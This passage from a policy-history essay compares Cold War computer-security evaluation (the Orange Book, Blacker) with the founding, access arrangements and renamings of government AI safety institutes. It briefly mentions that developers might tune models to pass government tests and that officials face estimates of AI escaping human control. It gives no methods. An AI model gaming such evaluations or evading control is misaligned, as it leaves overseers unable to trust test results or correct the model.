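| C1 | Users log in and control who shares their files | At least 5, within 1 to 3 months of testing |
| C2 | The system records each person's actions and clears old data from reused storage | As for C1 |
| B1 | Every file and program has a secrecy label, and the system enforces the two rules above | At least 15, within 2 to 4 months |
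| B2 | The design follows a formal, documented model of security | As for B1 |
| B3 | A "convincing argument" that the specification fits the model | As for B1 |
| A1 | A proof, made with approved software, that the specification fits the model | At least 25, within 3 to 6 months |

Evaluators needed computer science degrees or the equivalent, and a team for class A1 had to include at least two people with master's degrees. The center could therefore rely on qualifications from another discipline, whereas Britain's AI taskforce counted years of experience in frontier AI.

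The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), a guide for vendors, explains how the center evaluated products. A company declared any foreign interests and sent in a proposal, which had to include evidence of a market. If the center accepted the proposal, evaluators studied the product's design and estimated its class. The company then had to stop developing that release while the evaluators examined and tested it. The center published a report and added the product to a public list. Companies volunteered for evaluation, as AI developers do for the institutes' tests, but those seeking class B1 or higher had to let evaluators analyse their source code.

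### How Blacker reached class A1

In 1984, the System Development Corporation began work on Blacker, a set of devices for protecting the military's Defense Data Network. On an earlier project, the company's mathematicians had written formal specifications separately from the programmers, who finished first and changed the design as they went. The mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the finished code. For Blacker, the company therefore taught the programmers the notation and had the mathematicians check design documents and code. Even so, they wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it worked.

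The center gave Blacker class A1 in 1991, after five years of evaluation. The proof behind the grade covered the design but not the encryption functions, because the developers judged that proving both was beyond the state of the art. Blacker also fitted the criteria awkwardly. Schaefer explains in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. In a network, it is not always clear what counts as a "program" or a "file".

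The center had once expected to add a class A2, which would require proofs of the code itself, but such proofs took too long. On one successful project, specialists verified two to six lines a day, and probably fewer than 200 people could do such work. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would take one person roughly 33 to 100 years. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called it a "travesty" to prove a design without proving the program. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs of code were useless if the specification was wrong, and that checking designs was the quickest way to find flaws. Both arguments have merit, but a buyer who saw "verified design" on a certificate could easily have thought the product itself was verified.

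### Slow grades and few customers

A product could lose its market before its evaluation was finished. Digital Equipment Corporation began planning a class A1 kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype in 1984, but full field tests started only in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive, many customers had moved to workstations, and the kernel lacked support for Ethernet, a common way to connect computers. Export controls would also have limited sales. The company cancelled the project in 1990. Honeywell obtained a class A1 rating for its SCOMP system in 1985 but sold fewer than 30 of the original version.

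Steven Lipner, the manager who cancelled the VAX kernel, had also served on Anderson's panel. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) describes how hard the criteria were to apply even at the lower levels. A 1982 draft named IBM's RACF, a security add-on, as an example of a class C2 product. The center left such examples out of the final text, and in 1984 it rated RACF only C1. Evaluators and vendors argued about interpretations in an online forum with more than 2,500 entries, including one from 1988 in which an evaluator defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant.

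Lipner's figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Only 15 reached class B2 or higher, and four of those reached A1. A 1987 federal policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required class C2 for systems that handled national security information. The number of evaluations rose, but it peaked in 1994, two years after the target.

The criteria suited the armed forces better than other buyers. Banks worried most about unauthorized changes to their records, while the Orange Book concentrated on unauthorized reading, and few businesses had anything like military clearances. The model caused trouble in the armed forces too, where an experimental naval email system based on it was almost unusable. Government departments often asked for high security and then relaxed the requirement, because the cheaper, less secure products were also more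 modern. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products.

### The 1987 Act and the international criteria

Civil libertarians and members of Congress objected when the Reagan administration extended the NSA's role to sensitive information in civilian computers. Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA. This gave the bureau part of the job that Inman had refused it in 1980.

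The work continued after 1987, but Congress had divided the mandate between the two agencies, and the NSA kept evaluating products for classified use. The case therefore doesn't prove that a whole mandate can move from a security agency to a standards agency without interrupting the work. In 1992 the two agencies issued a joint draft of new federal criteria. The events of 1976 are a warning, because the Air Force's decision ended one of the main projects and left a gap from which the department had trouble recovering. Other projects survived because Walker, then at the Pentagon's research agency, had a budget of his own to fund them. The work could move in 1987 because both agencies had staff and a reason to continue it, and a similar move for the American AI center would depend on the same conditions.

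By then other countries were writing criteria too. European governments thought the Orange Book was wrong to tie security features to assurance, the evidence that the features work. The American classes had no natural place for a device with few features but very strong assurance. The international Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s, mostly followed the European approach. They also helped vendors, who had been paying for separate American and European evaluations. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under the scheme and nine more accepted the results.

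A shared standard did not make the tests informative. In the late 1990s independent researchers showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014 the American body that had inherited the center's work announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only narrowly specified features. The original kind of evaluation had continued through two transfers between institutions before this change.

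### What the universities gained and lost

The Defense Department began holding public seminars on computer security in July 1979. The IEEE, an engineering society, held its first Symposium on Security and Privacy the following year, which gave researchers a meeting that the department did not run. University courses spread more slowly. The NSA named its first university centers of academic excellence in the subject in 1999, 18 years after it opened its own computer security center. Even then, the paper *Ware to Start?* recommended starting university courses with the Ware report, because the problems the report identified were still relevant about 30 years later.

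The military had meanwhile funded research at SRI, the University of California at Los Angeles and the University of Texas, among other places, but with conditions. The center required developers to convert approved proof software to Multics, an older system, just as many users were moving to standalone machines. The government then put export controls on the software. Walker, who had done as much as anyone to create the center, complained that its staff were smothering tools they should promote.

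The history gives considerable support to the idea that early government criteria can set a field's questions before its methods are sound. By the early 1980s, computer security had agreed methods but few of the other milestones of a mature field. Most experts wanted a kernel, the Bell–LaPadula model and a formal proof. A decade later, networks and personal computers had made that programme look narrow. Lipner, whose own product failed in this market, thinks the programme diverted much of the research community into unproductive work.

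Other views persisted despite the criteria, however. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI published a rival definition of security in 1982, a year before the Orange Book appeared. John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory argued in 1985 that a system could satisfy Bell and LaPadula's main theorem even if it answered every request by downgrading all its secrets to the lowest level. Specialists still disagreed in the 1990s about whether this refuted the model, but the criticism was public and came from a government researcher.

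The AI institutes have so far not assigned models to classes, which was the center's most rigid step. Pressure to assign them may grow if governments accredit testing firms, as Singapore plans to, or license auditors, as one American draft bill proposes. Developers would then have a reason to design models to score well on the tests. A five-year evaluation like Blacker's would be useless for a frontier model, which its developer may replace within months.

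## Why governments did not wait for universities

Aeronautics and computer security show that a government laboratory can reasonably come before most university departments in its subject. These precedents do not explain why about ten governments acted on AI within two years, or why the first of them built their own units instead of paying professors. Five explanations are plausible: a burst of political attention, the need for access to models that companies owned, the limits of universities, imitation among governments, and the influence of a small network of researchers and donors. Several could be true at once, but they predict different things about where institutes would appear and what they would do.

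### A short period of attention

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes during "policy windows", when people are paying attention to a problem, someone has a workable solution, and politicians have the motive and opportunity to adopt it. The solution may have to exist before politicians notice the problem, because attention often moves on before anyone can design one from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Most windows close without major change. A window for AI would have lasted a year or two, far less time than a discipline needs to mature, so Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect governments to act soon after an alarming event, using whatever expertise was at hand.

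OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called for new regulatory authorities, independent audits and public money for technical safety research. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said it was not too early to "set up institutions".

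Ministers first announced the British taskforce before either warning, in the Integrated Review Refresh, a paper on defence and foreign policy that RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March, nine days before the open letter. According to the AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023), this group of government advisers had urged rapid action in a memo of December 2022, but its aim was to build national capability in foundation models. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, from April 2023, has a similar emphasis. The money was to go into infrastructure and public service procurement, and safety mattered largely because people would not adopt systems they did not trust.

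The warnings therefore cannot have created the taskforce, but they probably helped to turn it toward safety over the following months. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, similarly finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the idea that AI threatened humanity. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak surprised the heads of the three companies at a meeting in May by asking why they had signed the extinction statement. (The order of events is doubtful. The meeting took place about three weeks before a speech Sunak gave on 12 June, and so about a week before the statement came out. Either the three had signed early and Sunak knew, or someone's memory has combined two conversations.)

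Other governments reacted to ChatGPT too. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines the first international initiatives on generative AI, including a G7 process and the British summit. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* reviews 63 US federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. The US government had thus been planning for AI for years, but it announced a safety institute only after ChatGPT. Australia doesn't fit this pattern well, since it waited until November 2025 to announce an institute. Neither does the Computer Security Center, which opened more than ten years after the Ware report and without any comparable public alarm.

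### Access to the models

Companies owned the models and had a commercial interest in the results of any tests. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that states needed credible external evaluations because the laboratories' own were not enough for proper oversight. But the non-profit ARC Evals had already shown that an external evaluator need not be part of a government. Access to models can explain why governments set up the institutes only if a state can get more access than a non-profit or a professor can. In that case, governments with influence over the leading companies would be expected to have built testing units, and other governments to have done different work.

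Sunak obtained a promise of access from all three companies at the May meeting, which no professor could have done. Araujo suggests that companies cooperate partly because they expect stricter rules if they refuse. But when British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the companies refused because other governments, democratic or not, might then ask for the same. According to TIME, the officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

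So the tests ran on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch them and adjust a model to pass. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or to require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of their questions. For example, they could ask about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to design advanced experiments with it could do the same with a dangerous one. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models that had not yet launched.

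*Signals in the Noise* (2026) concludes that no other independent body has achieved this level of access. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that when Anthropic decided Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only evaluator from outside the United States that could examine it, and the institute published its findings within a week. However, *Signals in the Noise* warns that close collaboration reduces the willingness to enforce rules and risks regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such a relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

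Access explains Britain well and the United States fairly well. It explains little about Singapore or Canada, whose institutes have worked mostly on public models or through academic research. The NSA's center fits the explanation better than those two institutes do, because it obtained source code from vendors who wanted its higher grades.

### What universities lacked

Universities had less computing power than AI companies, paid less and moved slowly. These disadvantages were probably not the deciding reason governments set up their own institutes, because in 2023 the new institutes mostly had the same ones. The British government could not match company salaries either, and in early 2025 its institute still lacked the infrastructure and expertise to study model weights. It ran its tests through a chat interface, so the testers did not need to train large models. The government was also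 putting about £900 million into a new supercomputer and a shared research facility for AI, and could have paid academics to use them for safety work.

The argument that universities were too slow is stronger, as the contrast between Britain's taskforce and Canada's grants showed. A British doctoral student who began in autumn 2024 would normally finish in 2027 or 2028, several generations of AI models later. Araujo also credits the early institutes' success partly to their small size and freedom from complicated procedures. But universities are not slow at everything. Singapore could designate a university centre as its institute as soon as it decided to have one.

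These shortages explain why universities had done little frontier safety research by 2023, but not why governments chose not to fix the shortages first. The NACA, with its wind tunnels, is a better example of a government body that supplied equipment universities could not afford.

### Copying between governments

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three pressures that make organizations in the same line of work alike: demands from those an organization depends on, imitation under uncertainty, and the shared training of professionals. When an organization's goals are unclear or its methods poorly understood, its leaders can save effort and gain legitimacy by copying an organization that others admire, whether or not this improves performance. On this theory, the immaturity of AI safety would have encouraged governments to copy one another, and institutes with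 similar names would have appeared around the summits, including in countries with no frontier company to test.

Araujo considers AI safety institutes perhaps the first model of AI governance that several governments adopted in a similar form, and finds that the British process heavily influenced the American and Japanese ones. Kamala Harris, then vice president, announced the American institute in a speech at the US embassy in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. Japan took the name and much of the form, but announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own. It planned to use its foreign partners' work instead.

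Others have continued to copy the institute design. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent, building on Kenya's role in the international network. It would test African AI models and study regional risks, so founders can copy the design and still choose different work. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement to share evaluation methods and research findings with its Australian counterpart, which may make the two institutes more alike.

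Imitating other governments cannot explain the first institute, although the British government did model its taskforce on the one that bought Covid-19 vaccines. It also does not explain why the hosts ranged from a metrology agency to a university. A government that copies another's institute still has to choose a host, and it usually picks an organization it already has.

### A small network of people and donors

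The most critical explanation is that one community both described the danger and supplied the people to deal with it. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and co-authors call it an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows the community's forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings. The community combines moral convictions with factual claims, and the paper argues that outsiders need to understand this to judge the claims. Established disciplines have orthodoxies too, but they usually have rival schools and referees who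 do not share the same friends and funders.

The funders drew particular criticism in 2023. That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose experts testified to Congress.

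The foundation also had connections with AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, though he promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that a licensing system would protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

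Byline Times (2023) made similar complaints about Britain two days before the Bletchley summit. It reported that Paul Christiano, an adviser to the taskforce, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when the foundation made its grant to OpenAI, where he worked at the time. Holden Karnofsky, who had led the foundation, now advised Christiano's research centre, one of the taskforce's partners. The ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. These ties do not prove that his advice was wrong, but a minister without technical staff would have struggled to judge whether it was.

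Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that they did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. According to a 2022 document, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but fellows did not need to share any particular worldview. Several congressional offices said that elected members or senior staff made the decisions. Fortune (2023) called Open Philanthropy's influence covert, which seems too strong, because Open Philanthropy stated on its website that the fellows would help draft legislation.

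The better reply is that governments were short of technical experts. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that government offices should ideally have permanent experts of their own, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Politico found that both supporters and critics attributed the network's growth largely to Washington's shortage of technical staff. A government that refused help from this community in 2023 would have had to rely more on the AI companies, which were not neutral. New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, advised Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. In November 2024, Hassabis was the guest at the cabinet meeting where Labour ministers agreed to commit to AI.

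Officials did check some of the advice. Although the House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow on its staff, its leaders sent NIST their critical letter about AI safety research two months after Politico's article. In Britain, the taskforce's advisers from national security had their own reasons to worry about weapons. But officials can check a grant procedure more easily than an estimate of how likely AI is to escape human control, and they had few independent experts to ask about such estimates.

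The network explains Britain's turn to safety well, but it only partly explains the American institute's early staffing and explains little about Japan or Singapore. Its small size was normal for a young field, and the NACA and the Computer Security Center also depended on small circles. Private donors with stakes in the companies being examined are more unusual. AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog that takes long-term risks seriously, still argues that effective altruism and longtermism receive outsized resources.

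| Case | Political attention | Access | Limits of universities | Imitation | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Changed the taskforce's purpose | Strong fit | Speed mattered most | Copied its own vaccine taskforce | Strong fit |
| United States | Strong fit | Good fit from August 2024 | Partial fit | Strong fit | Partial fit |
| Japan | Partial fit | Poor fit | Unclear | Strong fit | Little sign |
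| Singapore | Partial fit | Poor fit | Poor fit; a university does the work | Strong fit | Little sign |
| Canada | Partial fit | Poor fit | Poor fit; professors do much of the work | Strong fit | Partial fit |
| NACA | The war helped | Poor fit | Strong fit | Copied a British committee | Strong fit |
| Computer Security Center | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit | Little sign | Strong fit |

It takes several of these explanations to account for the British case. Attention and the network turned a taskforce for AI adoption into one for AI safety, and access gave ministers a reason to keep the work inside government. Most governments that founded institutes later had weaker reasons of their own, but they had an example to copy. The limits of universities were a background condition almost everywhere but had little effect by themselves.

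### Science for decisions

All five explanations assume that a mature academic field should normally come before a government institute. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, gave reasons to doubt this in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about the scientists who advise American regulators. Jasanoff distinguished research science, done mainly in universities to discover something original, from regulatory science, usually done in government or industry to inform a decision. The results of regulatory science often appear in reports that journals would not publish, and its deadlines come from laws and politics. Regulators, unlike researchers, have to accept or reject the evidence available, and waiting for more data is also a decision with consequences.

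Academic peers judge research by the methods they accept, but courts, legislatures and the press also judge regulatory science, asking whether the work followed an approved protocol and supports the decision. Jasanoff did not regard regulatory science as merely a lower grade of research. It often deals with questions at the edge of current knowledge, where facts and policy are hard to separate, so it can be more uncertain and contested than ordinary laboratory work.

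Before a developer releases a model, the institutes' testers want to know whether that particular model helps with a particular kind of attack. Few professors could build a career on that question. Jade Leung and Oliver Ilott, then leaders of the British institute, wrote that evaluations give governments a basis for deciding "if, when, and how to intervene".

The institutes have adopted the deadlines of regulatory science without most of its safeguards. A drug regulator usually has to give reasons for its decisions, and companies can challenge them in court. The British institute makes no binding decisions, and in its first years it often did not disclose even whether companies had acted on its findings. That left little for outside scientists to check or for courts to review. The lack of safeguards is a better criticism of the early institutes than their having come before university departments.

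Although the institutes came before a mature academic field, they were late relative to the products they examined. Araujo dates the growth of safety evaluations, inside companies and a few non-profits, to late 2022 and early 2023. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT by the time any government tested a frontier model.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of weak tests

A weak test is still worth something if officials understand how weak it is. Suppose that a model has some dangerous ability with probability *p*, and that a test detects the ability, if present, with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the remaining probability of danger is

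*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 20% and the test catches half of such abilities, a clean result lowers the probability to about 11%. A test that catches nine in ten would lower it to about 2%. The weaker test nearly halves the risk officials should assume, at little cost, but it does harm if a minister treats 11% as zero. In practice, nobody knows *d* for most tests of AI models. Irving has said the science is not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks", and the institute does not certify models as safe.

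*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes how advocates used the danger of AI-designed pathogens to win politicians' attention, then lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current systems posed only a limited risk of this kind. Leicht thinks safety advocates pushed for binding rules too soon, which imposed immediate burdens for later benefits and gave opponents time to organize. But Leicht treats the institutes as the main success of the period. They built expertise, met little resistance when governments founded them, and would have standing when attention returned to AI. This supports founding expert bodies early and regulating later, although Leicht concedes that the argument is weaker if AI's dangers arrive suddenly.

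If Britain had waited for universities instead of setting up an institute, it would have had no evaluators ready when Anthropic withheld Mythos. Waiting a few years would not have given academics a fixed target to catch up with, because the companies kept improving their models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that a capability gap already exists between the British institute and the companies it evaluates.

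Chatham House (2026) argues that governments should go further and give institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, with trigger conditions set in advance. Its case for acting before the crisis is strong, because nobody can recruit a trusted team in the middle of one. But such powers would make weak methods much more harmful, because a false alarm that triggers emergency measures could interrupt services that many people use, rather than just cause an argument. With present methods, there is a good case for institutes that test and warn, but a weaker one for letting a single test result trigger a shutdown.

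### What universities have gained or lost

The known appointments suggest that the institutes mostly did not harm universities by hiring away their few specialists. According to TIME, the British institute poached well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the senior academics who joined it early kept their university posts or soon returned to them. If the second-hand estimate of 1,100 full-time staff in the field in 2025 is roughly right, the institute's hundred or so technical experts would make up nearly a tenth of the total. That is enough to affect the supply of researchers, but companies employ far more people who might otherwise teach.

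Besides the Canadian and British research grants, universities have gained tools. The British institute's Inspect software is free to use, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* credits it with spreading the ability to run evaluations even where governments do not share authority. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a five-language benchmark on how models respond when users try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. Academic groups can use material like this without a company's permission.

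How much of the field's growth the institutes caused is hard to say. Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have multiplied since 2023, but models were also improving quickly and philanthropic funding was growing. Lasting university posts would be better evidence than papers, because a one-year grant can fund a paper without keeping the researcher in the field. There is no good count of such posts, or of how many institute staff have moved into them.

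## What the renamings show about how fragile the institutes are

Between February 2025 and autumn 2026, the British institute and the international network each changed names once, and the American center changed its name twice. A change of name often has little to do with whether an institute has been damaged. The renamings could still suggest that governments built these bodies too early, because AI safety had no established profession to defend it and politicians could relabel and redirect the institutes as they pleased. That argument is partly right, but it treats a change of name as damage.

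### What an institute can lose

An institute can lose its name, mandate, money, staff, leaders, freedom to publish or legal existence. If it tests other people's models, it can also lose access to them. It is fragile in any of these respects if someone can take what it has away quickly and easily, even if no one has yet. Some losses are easier to undo than others. A minister can restore a name in an afternoon, but a team of specialists may take years to rebuild once its members have found other jobs.

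In September 2026 the British institute lost its early access to new American models, although by most other measures it was stronger than ever. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House had asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The quoted justification was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration then changed its mind (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*), and access resumed after 17 days.

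No British minister had made either decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give the institute a right of access, but even that might not have helped much here. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to make an American company defy the US government before the model was on sale anywhere.

### Changes between 2024 and late 2026

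The table compares the three renamed bodies with two institutes that kept their names. Arrows show changes from 2024 to late 2026. Entries without an arrow either list what changed or describe something that stayed much the same. The American center's 2026 entries on money, leadership and publication come from ABC News.

| | United Kingdom | United States | Network | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
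| Name | "Safety" → "Security" | "Safety" → "Standards and Innovation" → a third name with "Super Intelligence" | "Safety" → "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" | Same | Same |
| Mandate | Bias ruled out, criminal misuse added; loss of control kept | Discrimination, privacy and watermarks dropped; foreign models added | Joint testing methods | Content assurance no longer a separate heading; societal impact added | Broad, with a recent move toward security |
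| Money | £100 million at the start → a further £120 million | $10 million a year | No sign of its own budget | Part of a S$50 million grant to its host | C$50 million → a further C$50 million |
| Staff | Over 30 technical researchers → over 100 technical experts | No full count; some departures | Members' staff | University researchers | Small office → office and academics on grants |
| Leadership | New directors; Jade Leung now part-time | Permanent director → acting director | American chair → British coordinator | No sign of a change | No sign of a change |
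| Publication | Mostly private results → regular public reports | Public test reports → publication stopped | Joint test results → results and a guide | Joint test results | Newly founded → research and guidance |
| Access to models | Voluntary → voluntary, with a 17-day gap | Two voluntary agreements → five | None of its own | Mostly public models | None → agreement with Cohere |
| Legal basis | No statute | No statute; a bill is pending | Joint statement | Designation by a government agency | Government decision and a contract to 2029 |

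The British institute and the American center both dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute now has more money, more specialists and more public results than before. The American center's budget stayed flat, and it lost two directors and, apparently, its freedom to publish.

The worst American losses did not coincide with a renaming either. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, and officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing in June. By then the center had used its second name for about a year, and it did not get its third until the autumn. Someone who watched only the names would have raised the alarm ten months before these losses began and seen no further warning when they came.

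Other agencies have lost capacity without changing their names. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American power grids, hospitals and elections from hackers, has lost nearly a third of its staff since Donald Trump returned to office. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 people.

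### Does a new name mean a new mandate?

Of the four renamings, only the American one of June 2025 came with a substantially different list of tasks. Even then, the new name and the new tasks, which Howard Lutnick announced together, both followed from a change in the administration's AI policy. The administration could have rewritten the tasks and kept the name, as officials at one stage intended.

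In Britain, Peter Kyle ruled out work on bias, but the institute was doing very little of it anyway. The AI Security Institute still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". Its large study of how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science* in December 2025, ten months after the renaming. Persuasion can be a security problem, but the research fits just as well under the old heading of societal impacts.

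The center's third name had even less to do with its work, since its tasks stayed almost the same. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new term as part of a wider effort by Trump and technology executives to change how people talk about AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the whole federal government has adopted the term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. Because the change also applies to the armed forces, it is poor evidence of how fragile one small office in the Commerce Department is.

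Mandates have also changed at institutes that kept their names, as the Singaporean and Canadian columns show. A new name is a reason to check whether the mandate has changed, but checking requires reading the institute's task list and publications.

### Who owned the word "safety"?

The next premise is that ministers could rewrite the institutes' tasks because no profession had the authority to define AI safety. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for "jurisdiction", a recognized claim to define and handle certain problems. Doctors have jurisdiction over disease, so a health minister who announced that heart attacks were no longer a medical matter would look ridiculous. Kyle and Lutnick did not run that risk because AI safety researchers disagreed about what their subject included, as members of Congress had complained in 2023.

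Engineers who assess aircraft, railways and chemical plants have long had a definition of "safety". An international guide for standards writers defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. That definition would cover both a biased hiring system and a model that helps to make a weapon, provided that people find the risk intolerable. But safety engineers had little say in the new institutes, which recruited mainly from frontier laboratories and the organizations around them.

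A simpler explanation for the ministers' freedom is that no legislature had written the institutes' tasks into law. The EU AI Office works on the same unsettled subject, but the AI Act protects its duties. The field is equally young in Brussels, London and Washington, so its age cannot explain the difference.

The lack of a profession probably made the changes politically easier. When Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name, individual experts and campaign groups objected, but no society could speak for thousands of practitioners and say that a minister had misused their word. Established sciences have such societies, and recent American history is a hard test of how much protection they can offer.

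### Bodies with established fields behind them

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to give members neutral advice on science and technology. Technology assessment was a fairly new activity, but the office drew on established sciences and put outside experts on its panels. It published about 750 reports. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, they cut off its funding, and it closed in September 1995, when it had roughly 140 staff and an annual budget of about $22 million. Congress never repealed the act, so the office has a legal basis that the American AI center still lacks. It has nonetheless had no employees for three decades.

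The research office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on older disciplines, including toxicology and epidemiology, and had about ten times as many people. The agency announced in July 2025 that it would close the office and set up a smaller science office. *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, the agency's latest release of air pollution data lacked its usual analysis of cancer risk. The closure may not be the reason, but staff in a research office would normally be able to notice such an omission and object.

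CISA lost staff even though it has both a statute, from 2018, and a field with plenty of degrees, journals and jobs. Its acting director planned to hire 300 people, less than a third of the number who had left, while the White House proposed to eliminate nearly 900 more positions. Those who left included David Stern, the person most responsible for a programme that warned organizations about ransomware. State and local officials complained of slower help. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* that in August 2026 House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to find out which capabilities had gone.

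On 24 April 2026 the president dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board by email, although the board might seem the safest of the four. Congress created it in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across the country. AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter, notes that the law requires the board to exist and that its members serve six-year terms. The dismissed members had been finishing a report on the state of American science and were due to meet within two weeks.

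As a mature field, science had organizations that could object, and the Association of American Universities, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and others protested within days of the firings. The White House replied that the board's powers might need updating and that the foundation's work "continues uninterrupted" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation*). The protests do not appear to have led to any reinstatements.

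But the NSF's budget was better protected. The administration had tried the year before to cut the foundation's $9 billion budget by more than half, and Congress refused. Universities in every state receive NSF grants and can complain to their members of Congress. That gives them influence over the budget, which Congress sets, but little over appointments, which the president controls. Even so, the foundation has lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025, so defending its budget has not been enough to protect its workforce.

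These four cases show that an established field is not enough to protect an agency, even when a statute supports it, so the premise that maturity would have prevented the renamings is too strong. They cannot show that a mature field is useless, because they are on the list only because something went wrong. Other agencies may have escaped cuts because their fields were strong.

### How long agencies usually last

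Political scientists once thought that government agencies almost never died. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that 148 of the 175 organizations he studied from the American executive branch of 1923 still existed in 1973. That is a loss of 15% in 50 years, or about one in 300 a year. Kaufman did not count a change of name as a death, and by that standard every AI institute still exists.

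But Kaufman's method missed organizations that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, and those that already existed in 1923 had often survived their most dangerous years. David Lewis avoided both problems in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that 62% of them had ended, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. An agency is more likely to end when power passes to people who opposed its creation. In later work on agency design, Lewis adds that agencies insulated from presidential control tend to last longer.

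These findings suggest that the American center was at high risk of termination from the start. One president's administration founded it without a statute, inside a department whose head the next president would choose. The British institute had similar weaknesses, although Lewis studied only American agencies, and a British government with a majority can change a statute more easily than an American president can. Neither institute closed when the governing party changed, but that may be luck. Even if 62% of agencies are terminated over half a century, two could easily survive a change of government.

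### Four other causes of weakness

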